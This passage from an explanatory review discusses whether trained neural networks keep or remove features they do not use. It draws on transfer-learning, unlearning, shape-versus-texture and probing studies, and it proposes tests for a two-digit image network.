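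Colour was handled differently because the networks did not need it until the shape appeared. With moderate noise and a moderate penalty, they learned to use colour to push units below their ReLU thresholds. These units gave no output and incurred no penalty, and the colour was hard to read from their activations. When the shape arrived, its input combined with the stored colour signal and lifted some units above the threshold. A feature that is nearly unreadable in the activations can therefore still affect the answer later, so someone probing such a network should also read the values before the ReLU.

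Stroud and colleagues also varied the starting weights on the inputs. With weights ten times their usual size, width could be read out almost perfectly before training and stayed that way, which agrees with the lazy regime of Paccolat and colleagues. With weights of zero, readout accuracy for width began at chance and hardly rose. It dropped clearly during training only with the usual small random weights. Whether a study finds suppression can therefore depend on how strongly the untrained network responds to the feature.

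The researchers compared the networks with recordings from 376 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, starting with their first session on the task. As the monkeys gained experience, width became harder to decode from the neurons and average activity fell. The networks with moderate noise and a moderate penalty matched these changes best. The editors of the journal *eLife* judged the evidence that the brain uses the same mechanism to be incomplete, but the results for the artificial networks do not depend on the comparison with monkeys.

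Dropout added some noise to the training of Alice's networks by randomly setting a quarter of the activations in certain layers to zero. But the training had no penalty on activations, and weight decay was too weak to act as one. Once the right digit had stopped interfering with the networks' answers, little in their training would have removed what was left of it.

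## How much of an ignored feature can be recovered when a network is reused

If traces of the right digit remain in Alice's layers, Bob should be able to use them. Researchers who think training suppresses unneeded features would expect his accuracy to fall well short of that of a network trained for his task, while those who think such features stay in the network unused would expect it to come close. His accuracy is informative if he retrains only the output layer. If he also retrains earlier layers, he may reach high accuracy either by recovering a feature that Alice's network still held or by learning it afresh from his own images.

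### Controls that separate recovery from relearning

One control is to freeze the same layers in an untrained copy of Alice's network and let Bob train the rest as before. The frozen random layers still pass on a good deal of information about the image, so the copy may be quite accurate. Only accuracy above the copy's can be attributed to Alice's training. If Bob gets lower accuracy with her layers than with random ones, her training has made his feature harder to use.

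Another comparison is to train the whole network from scratch on Bob's images. If the new network does as well as the reused one, Bob didn't need Alice's layers, whatever they contain.

Bob can also repeat both comparisons with very few images. Learning to recognise digits from pixels takes many examples, but reading out a feature that the frozen layers already represent clearly may take only a few. If the reused network does much better than one trained from scratch on 100 images, that is better evidence of recovery than reaching the same accuracy with 100,000. Failure with 100 images is less informative, because Bob may need more images to pick out a faint trace of the feature.

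The digit experiments of Mohamud and Brink include none of these controls. Starting Alice's right-hand weights at zero comes closest, since it removes her random weights for that half of the image, but Mohamud and Brink did not freeze an untrained network for comparison. Alice's accuracy on the mirrored dataset gives a rough estimate of the accuracy from training from scratch, though only for the fully connected network. Bob's dataset was also large. It had 60,000 new pairs of digits for every epoch, so he could see up to 600,000 images in ten epochs. His gains from retraining more layers could come entirely from relearning.

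The tasks with camels, beds and coffee use far fewer images, but Bob retrains only the output layer in them, so they cannot show what retraining earlier layers adds.

### When an easier feature hides a useful one

The best-known evidence for recovery from the last hidden layer concerns features that are useful for the original task. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that had ignored such a feature because an easier one gave nearly the same answer. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The network has to identify the type of bird, but in most training pictures the background matches it.

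The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of the dataset. The table shows its percentage accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. The groups are the four combinations of bird type and background for the ordinary test pictures, and the two bird types for the grey ones.

| Training pictures in which bird and background match | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
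| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network that relied most on the background could recognise the birds when the background was removed. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% for networks trained on the 95% version. But all these networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so some of what Kirichenko and colleagues recovered may have come from that earlier training.

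Their Dominoes experiments avoid this problem because the networks started from random weights. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows a harder image that determines the label: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. In the most extreme version, the top digit agreed with the label in every training image. The network then relied on the top digit alone, and its worst-group accuracy was 0% on test images where the halves could disagree. Retraining its last layer on images with unrelated halves raised this to about 99% for the 7s and 9s.

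Kirichenko and colleagues also ran a control that the two-digit study could use. They trained a network on the top digits alone, then retrained its last layer to classify the bottom halves, which were absent from the first round of training. Accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles, compared with 50% for guessing on each task. A network trained to tell 0 from 1 apparently has most of what is needed to tell a coat from a dress.

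In the extreme version, the network trained on complete images beat the control only for the 7s and 9s. For clothes and vehicles, the two did about equally well, so even a high score for clothes was not evidence that the network had learned anything about clothes. When the top digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the networks beat the control on all three datasets, apparently because the few images where the digit and label disagreed were enough to make the networks learn the harder feature.

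For Alice, the equivalent would be to train her network with the right half of every image blank, then give it to Bob to use on complete images. If black pixels are coded as zero, the first-layer weights on that half of her fully connected network would receive no gradient and would stay close to their random starting values. Comparing Bob's accuracy with this network and with the ordinary one at β = 0 would show how much accuracy he loses when an unrelated digit disturbs her training.

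None of these results is direct evidence about irrelevant features. The birds and the lower halves predicted the label, so learning to detect them was useful in training, whereas learning to detect an irrelevant feature is of no use to Alice at β = 0. Retraining the last layer also doesn't always remove the influence of the easier feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can help the worst group, but the networks remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

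Kirichenko and colleagues report a case where retraining the last layer was not enough. When shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures whose original textures had been replaced raised this to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%. These figures measure which cue a network uses, so they are only indirect evidence of how much shape information the layers below the last contain.

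### Why later layers are harder to reuse

The layers near the output are the most specialised for the original labels. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) measured where this specialisation begins by training image networks on small photographs and fitting a linear probe to every layer to predict the same labels. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, the probe reached 95% of the final accuracy by the seventh layer. The later layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, added little accuracy but compressed the activations. In a 34-layer ResNet, the tunnel began at layer 20.

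The researchers then gave the probes a new task. The networks had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but the probes had to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of object. In most cases the probes did best on the last layer before the tunnel and got worse from there to the output. The last hidden layer, which is the only one Bob reuses in the basic experiment, is therefore one of the worst to use for a new task.

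Masarczyk and colleagues also tested how much of an abandoned task comes back. They trained VGG-19 on five classes and then on five others, after which its accuracy on the original five fell from about 92% to 51%. They next fitted a new linear classifier to the original training data. Placed after the tunnel, it was right 56.1% of the time, but placed before the tunnel it reached 74.4%. Because only the classifier was retrained, this difference cannot come from relearned layers. (It is a case of forgetting, though. The pictures used in the second round did not contain the original objects, whereas the right digit is in every image Alice's network sees.)

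Tunnels were longer when the original task had fewer classes. In a ResNet-34 trained on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs, the tunnel began at layer 17 with all ten classes but at layer 9 with three or five. If the trend continues down to two classes, Alice's cat-and-dog network would probably have a long tunnel, and Bob should take its features from a layer well before the output.

These results are consistent with the earlier point that ten outputs leave at least 502 of the 512 directions in Alice's last hidden layer free. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which a layer's activations vary appreciably, excluding any with less than a thousandth of the variance of the strongest one. In VGG-19, the count fell to about the number of classes. In the earlier example with hidden units *a* + 0.01*s* and *a* − 0.01*s*, the direction that carries *s* has a ten-thousandth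 of the variance of the one that carries *a*, so the count is one even though Bob can recover *s*. A low count therefore means only that anything else the layer holds is faint. The probe scores fell, however, so in practice faintness or real loss made the new objects harder to recognise.

The study covered only image classifiers trained with labels, and its ResNets had shorter tunnels than its plainer networks. Where a tunnel starts therefore has to be measured for each network.

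### Losses that help the original task and hurt reuse

Two networks can perform equally well on the task they were trained for but differ greatly in how useful they are for other tasks. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each, and reused the networks for eight other datasets. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent. Softmax cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification. Label smoothing trains the network towards targets slightly below full certainty, and cosine softmax scores each class by the angle between its weights and the activations.

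| Loss | ImageNet | Pets, only last layer retrained | Cars, only last layer retrained | Cars, all layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 92.0 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 92.9 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 91.1 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 84.7 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Seven of the eight alternatives to softmax cross-entropy gave significantly better accuracy on ImageNet, but their last hidden layers were less useful for most of the new tasks. Kornblith and colleagues found that these losses separated the classes more sharply and made the last hidden layer's representations of images in the same class more similar. That helps with ImageNet, but the cars task requires telling apart car models that would fall in the same ImageNet class. Accuracy on pets fell less, probably because ImageNet has many classes for dog breeds.

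The choice of loss mainly affected the last third of the network, and the earlier layers were very similar across losses. This may be why the losses gave nearly equal results once all layers were retrained. The 91% for cars does not show how much detail the earlier layers had kept, because the networks could also have learned that detail from the new pictures of cars.

### What deliberate removal leaves behind

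Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to make a network forget something, also need to know how much can be recovered, but they want recovery to fail. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested twelve unlearning methods on a vision transformer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. They adapted it to ten classes and made it forget one, either birds in CIFAR-10 or petrol pumps in ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet.

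To look for the forgotten class inside the network, they used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. They picked out the features most specific to the class. Removing these from the original network cut its accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and changed its accuracy on the others by less than one. For each test image, they then changed the value of each chosen feature in the unlearned network to

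*u* + 10(*o* − *u*) = 10*o* − 9*u*

where *u* is its value in the unlearned network and *o* its value in the original network for the same image. The later layers of the unlearned network turned the result into an answer. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class after this change, in per cent, for four methods that had all brought it down to 0%.

| Method | Birds, layer 8 | Birds, layer 10 | Petrol pumps, layer 8 | Petrol pumps, layer 10 |
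|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the pretrained network without the class | 95.7 | 99.4 | 43.4 | 99.0 |
| Train with random labels for the class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.3 | 99.8 |
| Change the weights most important for the class (SalUn) | 63.3 | 96.3 | 33.2 | 100.0 |
| Reset some layers (EU-K) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

High accuracy on this test shows that the later layers can still use a strong bird signal, but the signal comes from the original network, and the unlearned network might no longer produce it. If unlearning has deleted a feature, *u* is 0 and the test inserts ten times the original value. If the feature is intact, *u* equals *o* and the test changes nothing. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class and that resetting layers deletes it, but the formula supports only the weaker conclusion about the later layers.

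The 0% for EU-K is ambiguous for the same reason. If a method resets only the layers after the tested one, the tested layer is unchanged, so the inserted value equals the existing one. Accuracy would stay at 0% even though the layer still fully represented birds.

Retraining without the class gave some of the highest scores, even though there should have been nothing to restore. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining, which had probably already taught the network about birds. That could plausibly explain why the network had bird features, but not how it connected them with the answer "bird", since it never saw a picture with that label while learning the ten classes. Perhaps the amplified features lowered its scores for the other nine classes. Repeating the test on a network pretrained without birds would help show whether the pretraining was responsible.

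Samanta and colleagues avoided this difficulty by restoring a single constant in their autoencoder. The constant is the same for every input, so any recovered ability to detect the feature must come from the network itself.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) and *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) both report that apparent forgetting in language models is often reversible.

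### What Bob can infer before choosing a network

Bob can learn a fair amount about each network by fitting a linear classifier to each of several layers. If a layer of Alice's network gives much better accuracy than the same layer of an untrained copy, her training has made something useful available to him. A poor score on the last hidden layer doesn't rule out the network, because an earlier layer may do much better. If he plans to retrain the whole network on a large dataset, these differences may hardly matter, as the cars results suggest.

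Mohamud and Brink hope that Bob can also learn how closely his task is related to Alice's. They conjecture that good accuracy after retraining only the last layer points to a strong correlation, and that accuracy far below what retraining more layers achieves points to a weak one. Their digit results fit this pattern, but the other studies give reasons to doubt that it holds in general.

Kornblith and colleagues kept both tasks the same and changed only the loss. Retraining just the last layer then gave between 15.3% and 60.3% accuracy on cars, while retraining all layers always gave about 91%. By the conjecture, Bob would conclude that the cars task is much less related to ImageNet in one case than in the other. The conjecture fails in the opposite direction in the Dominoes control. A network trained only on 0s and 1s reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s with a new last layer, though the two tasks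 shared no images and their labels could not have been correlated. The tasks had in common the kind of strokes that distinguish the digits.

The two-digit images would make a good test because β is known. Someone could train several of Alice's networks at each of five values of β, give Bob 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, and record the smallest number of layers he must retrain to get within, say, two points of his best accuracy. The number of layers that gives his best accuracy would be a poor measure, because retraining more layers improved his accuracy in the original experiment, so with unlimited images he might do best by retraining all of them at every β. The experimenter should repeat the procedure with the untrained copy to show how many layers Bob would have to retrain without any help from Alice.

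The harder part of the test is to hold β fixed while varying Alice's loss, the depth of her network, and the number of classes she distinguishes. The work on tunnels and losses suggests that each of these will change how many layers Bob has to retrain. If these changes affect that number as much as β does, Bob cannot infer the correlation from a downloaded network unless he also knows how Alice trained it.

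## Which tests can tell an unused feature from an absent one

Retraining layers can show whether a feature survives in a network, but not whether the network ever used it. A low attribution score, a failed probe or an output that has stopped responding can't establish this either, because each can have several causes. The direct test of use is still to change the feature in the input.

### Removing a feature from the picture

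The long dispute over whether image classifiers rely on texture shows how much the choice of test matters. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these pictures by texture, while people mostly went by shape, so many researchers concluded that such networks rely mainly on texture.

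Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that this test measures a preference. A network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape because the texture stands out more, yet do well without it on ordinary pictures. They also object that the "texture" in the test pictures often included colours and parts of outlines, and covered the background as well as the object. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

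*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds that these pictures separate shape and texture imperfectly. The usual score divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers, ignoring answers that match neither. A network that names the shape in five pictures out of 100 and the texture in another five scores 50%, the same as a network that names the shape in 50 and the texture in the other 50.

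Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They call this feature suppression, meaning a change to the picture, not an effect of training. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the patches. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

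Twenty people and a range of networks sorted 800 pictures into 16 categories. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
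| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed the images' texture, and almost three quarters when they shuffled parts of the images. They conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

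The results are good evidence against the claim that convolutional networks always depend mainly on texture. They are weaker evidence that shape matters more, because the two changes were not equally strong. By the study's measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Most of the 800 pictures were also ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy on average after the texture was smoothed, though the shuffle still reduced accuracy more in 88% of the classes.

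### When altered pictures look strange

Changing the input is a more direct test of whether a network uses a feature than attribution is, because using a feature means that the output depends on it. Attribution infers that dependence from gradients, often on faint images that the network never receives in practice. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that integrated gradients highlighted the null block in BlockMNIST, and concludes that the network used it in its decisions. But in the networks of Shah and colleagues, that block was highlighted because of feature leakage, and blacking it out changed almost none of the predictions.

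An altered picture can still mislead if it differs from the training data in more than the intended feature. Shuffling patches creates straight lines where they meet, and a network may fail because of those lines. To check this, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from shuffled pictures onto the originals. With an 8 × 8 grid, the networks kept the following percentages of their accuracy:

| Network | Lines only | Patches shuffled |
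|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

Shuffling did more harm than the lines alone, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the lines do not explain the whole effect. They may still explain much of it. The modern ResNet-50 lost about 66 points to shuffling, and the lines alone cost it about 45. ConvNeXtV2 lost almost as much to shuffling but only 9 points to the lines. Someone who saw only the last column would think that the two networks depended equally on local shape. (The lines also interrupt some real edges, so this control removes a little shape too.)

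Altered training pictures can cause the opposite error. Modern training often hides or replaces parts of pictures, so a network may perform well on shuffled patches because it was trained on damaged pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

A network that uses a feature can also keep its accuracy when that feature is removed, if another feature is enough for the right answer. *Null importance* (2026) notes that importance scores for single features need not identify the smallest set that matters, so it is worth removing features together. When Burgert and colleagues did so, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and almost gone with only colour. Accuracy also stays the same when the network's output scores change but its top answer doesn't, so a test of whether a feature is used should record those scores.

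### Weakly represented features that matter

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether a feature's importance can be judged by how strongly the activations represent it. They trained networks to report several independent features through separate outputs, so each feature had the same role once the network had computed it. They measured how strongly a layer represented a feature as the share of the variance in the layer's activations that a linear regression could predict from the feature's value.

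One of their networks took 32 inputs, each zero or one. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. As in the example from the introduction, the network learned both perfectly but represented the easy one far more strongly. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

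Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated, so the order of learning explained only part of it. Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over different activation patterns. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern tied to the four inputs.

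Features that were present in 10% of examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference arises because variance depends on how often a feature is present. If a feature is present with probability *p* and shifts the activations by a distance *d* when present, it contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*². That is 0.25*d*² at 50% and 0.09*d*² at 10%, so the rarer feature would account for just over a third as much variance even if the network responded to it just as strongly.

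Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to report eight features one after another. Just before the output, features that came earlier in the sequence generally accounted for more variance. In one experiment with pictures, ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though colour was the easiest feature for them to learn. Colour was also the easiest for plain convolutional networks, which represented it most strongly.

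To check that a weak representation could control the answer, Lampinen and colleagues changed the small network's activations along the direction for one feature. They could reverse all its answers about that feature without changing any about the other. This took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one. But when they kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network identified the easy feature perfectly and the hard one only at chance. An analysis limited to those two directions would have missed a feature that the network used in every answer.

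In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues explain why ignoring variance altogether would not help. The small network has two outputs, so all but two directions in its last hidden layer have no effect on its behaviour. Most weak signals are therefore irrelevant, and researchers have to test which ones matter. Changing the activations is a good way to test a direction, but only once researchers have found it. A strong change along one direction can also overwhelm another mechanism that normally contributes.

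*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a more recent example. A component that accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance in a set of concept vectors affected the tested behaviour more than the component that accounted for more variance. The review notes that this result may not generalise.

### How probes mislead

A probe can succeed because it computes the feature itself. A large enough nonlinear probe could learn to recognise the right digit from the raw pixels. Its success on the first layer of Alice's network would show that the layer passes on the necessary information, but not that the network has computed which digit it is. This matters for features like Hermann and Lampinen's hard one, where a probe can combine two inputs that the network has kept separate.

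A linear probe can fail even when the feature is fully present. Let *a* and *s* again stand for the animal and the setting, each +1 or −1. Suppose the hidden units are *h*₁ = *a* and *h*₂ = *as*, and the four kinds of photograph are equally common. Neither unit is correlated with *s*, so a linear probe fitted by logistic regression gives both units zero weight and does no better than chance. But *h*₁*h*₂ = *a*²*s* = *s*, so a probe that multiplies the units is always right.

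Nonlinear probes can fail in the same way if the code is complicated enough. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer then uses information that an ordinary probe could not read. Trained networks probably use simpler codes, but a failed probe still shows only that the feature isn't encoded in a way that the probe could read.

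A faint trace, like the one that only Samanta and colleagues' tree-based probe could detect, may count as present or absent depending on how precisely Bob can read the activations.

### A set of tests for the two-digit network

The two-digit images avoid the problem with strange pictures. At β = 0, the digits are independent, so giving an image the right half of another produces an image that could equally well have come from the training data. (At β = 1 this is no longer true, because the exchange creates pairs of different digits that Alice's network has never seen.)

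Let *l* be the left half of an image, *r* its right half and *r*′ the right half of another random image. For one of the network's ten output scores, *F*, compute

*S* = E[(*F*(*l*, *r*) − *F*(*l*, *r*′))²] / (2 Var(*F*))

with dropout turned off. *S* is 0 if the score does not depend on the right half and 1 if it depends on nothing else. For an output of 2*a* + 0.2*s*, where *s* now stands for the right half, *S* is about 1%. Averaging *S* over the ten scores would hide a large effect on one of them, so the experimenter should report all ten.

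The same formula works for a hidden layer if one sums the squared changes and the variances over its units. If *S* is exactly zero for a layer, the layer carries no information about the right half, and no probe is needed. *ICON decomposition* (2026) uses a related measure to find which variables in generated images affect a network's activations. That measure averages over the other variables first, so it would attribute none of the variation in the unit *h*₂ = *as* to *s*, whereas *S* would be 1 for that unit because it compares individual images.

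*S* can be small in a hidden layer even when the feature is present. In the earlier example, *S* is only 0.01% for the units *a* + 0.01*s* and *a* − 0.01*s*, yet Bob can still recover *s* from them. *S* can also be large when the activations respond only to the thickness of the digit's strokes and don't identify the digit. The set of tests therefore also needs probes.

The experimenter should fit a linear and a nonlinear probe after every layer, using images with β = 0 so that the probes cannot use the left digit. Fitting the same probes to the raw pixels and to an untrained copy of the network shows how well they perform without Alice's training. Retraining the later layers, with the controls for relearning described in the previous section, is an even stronger probe. Samanta and colleagues tested their repairs on inputs without the feature, and Bob should likewise check that his network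 does not report a digit when the right half is empty.

Integrated gradients can also show where in the right half the output is sensitive. Mohamud and Brink used only a black baseline, so the experimenter should also try training images and images with a different digit on one side as baselines. A baseline that differs from the input only in the right half gives the left half a score of zero, so comparing the halves requires a second map, made with a baseline that differs only in the left half.

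For each baseline, one can divide the mean absolute score on the right half of the image by the mean on the left half, in both trained and untrained networks. A simple edge filter should give a ratio of about 1 on MNIST-MNIST, since both halves come from the same collection. If Alice's trained networks give about the same ratio as the filter and the untrained networks, the map may mostly reflect salience, as Clark and colleagues warn.

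It would be sensible to try the tests first on networks where the answer is known. One such network multiplies the right half of its input by zero before the first layer, so the right digit is absent from every layer. Another is trained to name both digits and then has its second output removed, so its last hidden layer should still contain information about the right digit. The table shows how to interpret the results for one layer of Alice's network.

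| Output changes after the exchange | Activations change | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Conclusion about the right digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Chance | Chance | Absent from this layer |
| No | Yes | Above chance | Above chance | Present but unused |
| No | Yes | Chance | Above chance | Hidden from linear probes and unused |
| No | Yes | Chance | Chance | Undecided |
| Yes | Yes | Above chance | Above chance | Present, and the network uses the right half |
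| Yes | Yes | Chance | Chance | Undecided, though the network uses the right half |

In the fourth row, the trace may be too faint or the code too complicated for the probes, or the activations may reflect something other than the digit's identity. If Bob retrains the later layers on a few hundred images and does better than with frozen random layers, the digit was hidden. Otherwise, the result remains undecided. In the last row, the network may use only the brightness of the right half, so the experimenter should also replace the right digit with another example of the same digit and compare the changes.

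The table has no column for attribution because an attribution map cannot distinguish an absent feature from an unused one. Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, so it gives the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function, even if only one of them represents the feature internally. If the right half of the map is dark, another test is needed to determine whether the feature is absent or unused.

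A "No" in the first column also needs a threshold, because a trained network's output will rarely be completely insensitive to half of its input. The right digit could count as practically unused if *S* is below 1% for all ten scores, but researchers should publish the values so that others can choose a stricter limit.

Bob's above-chance accuracy at β = 0 after retraining only the output layer shows that the right digit was present in the last hidden layer. Mohamud and Brink did not report how much Alice's scores change when the right halves are exchanged, but anyone with her saved networks could measure that without further training.
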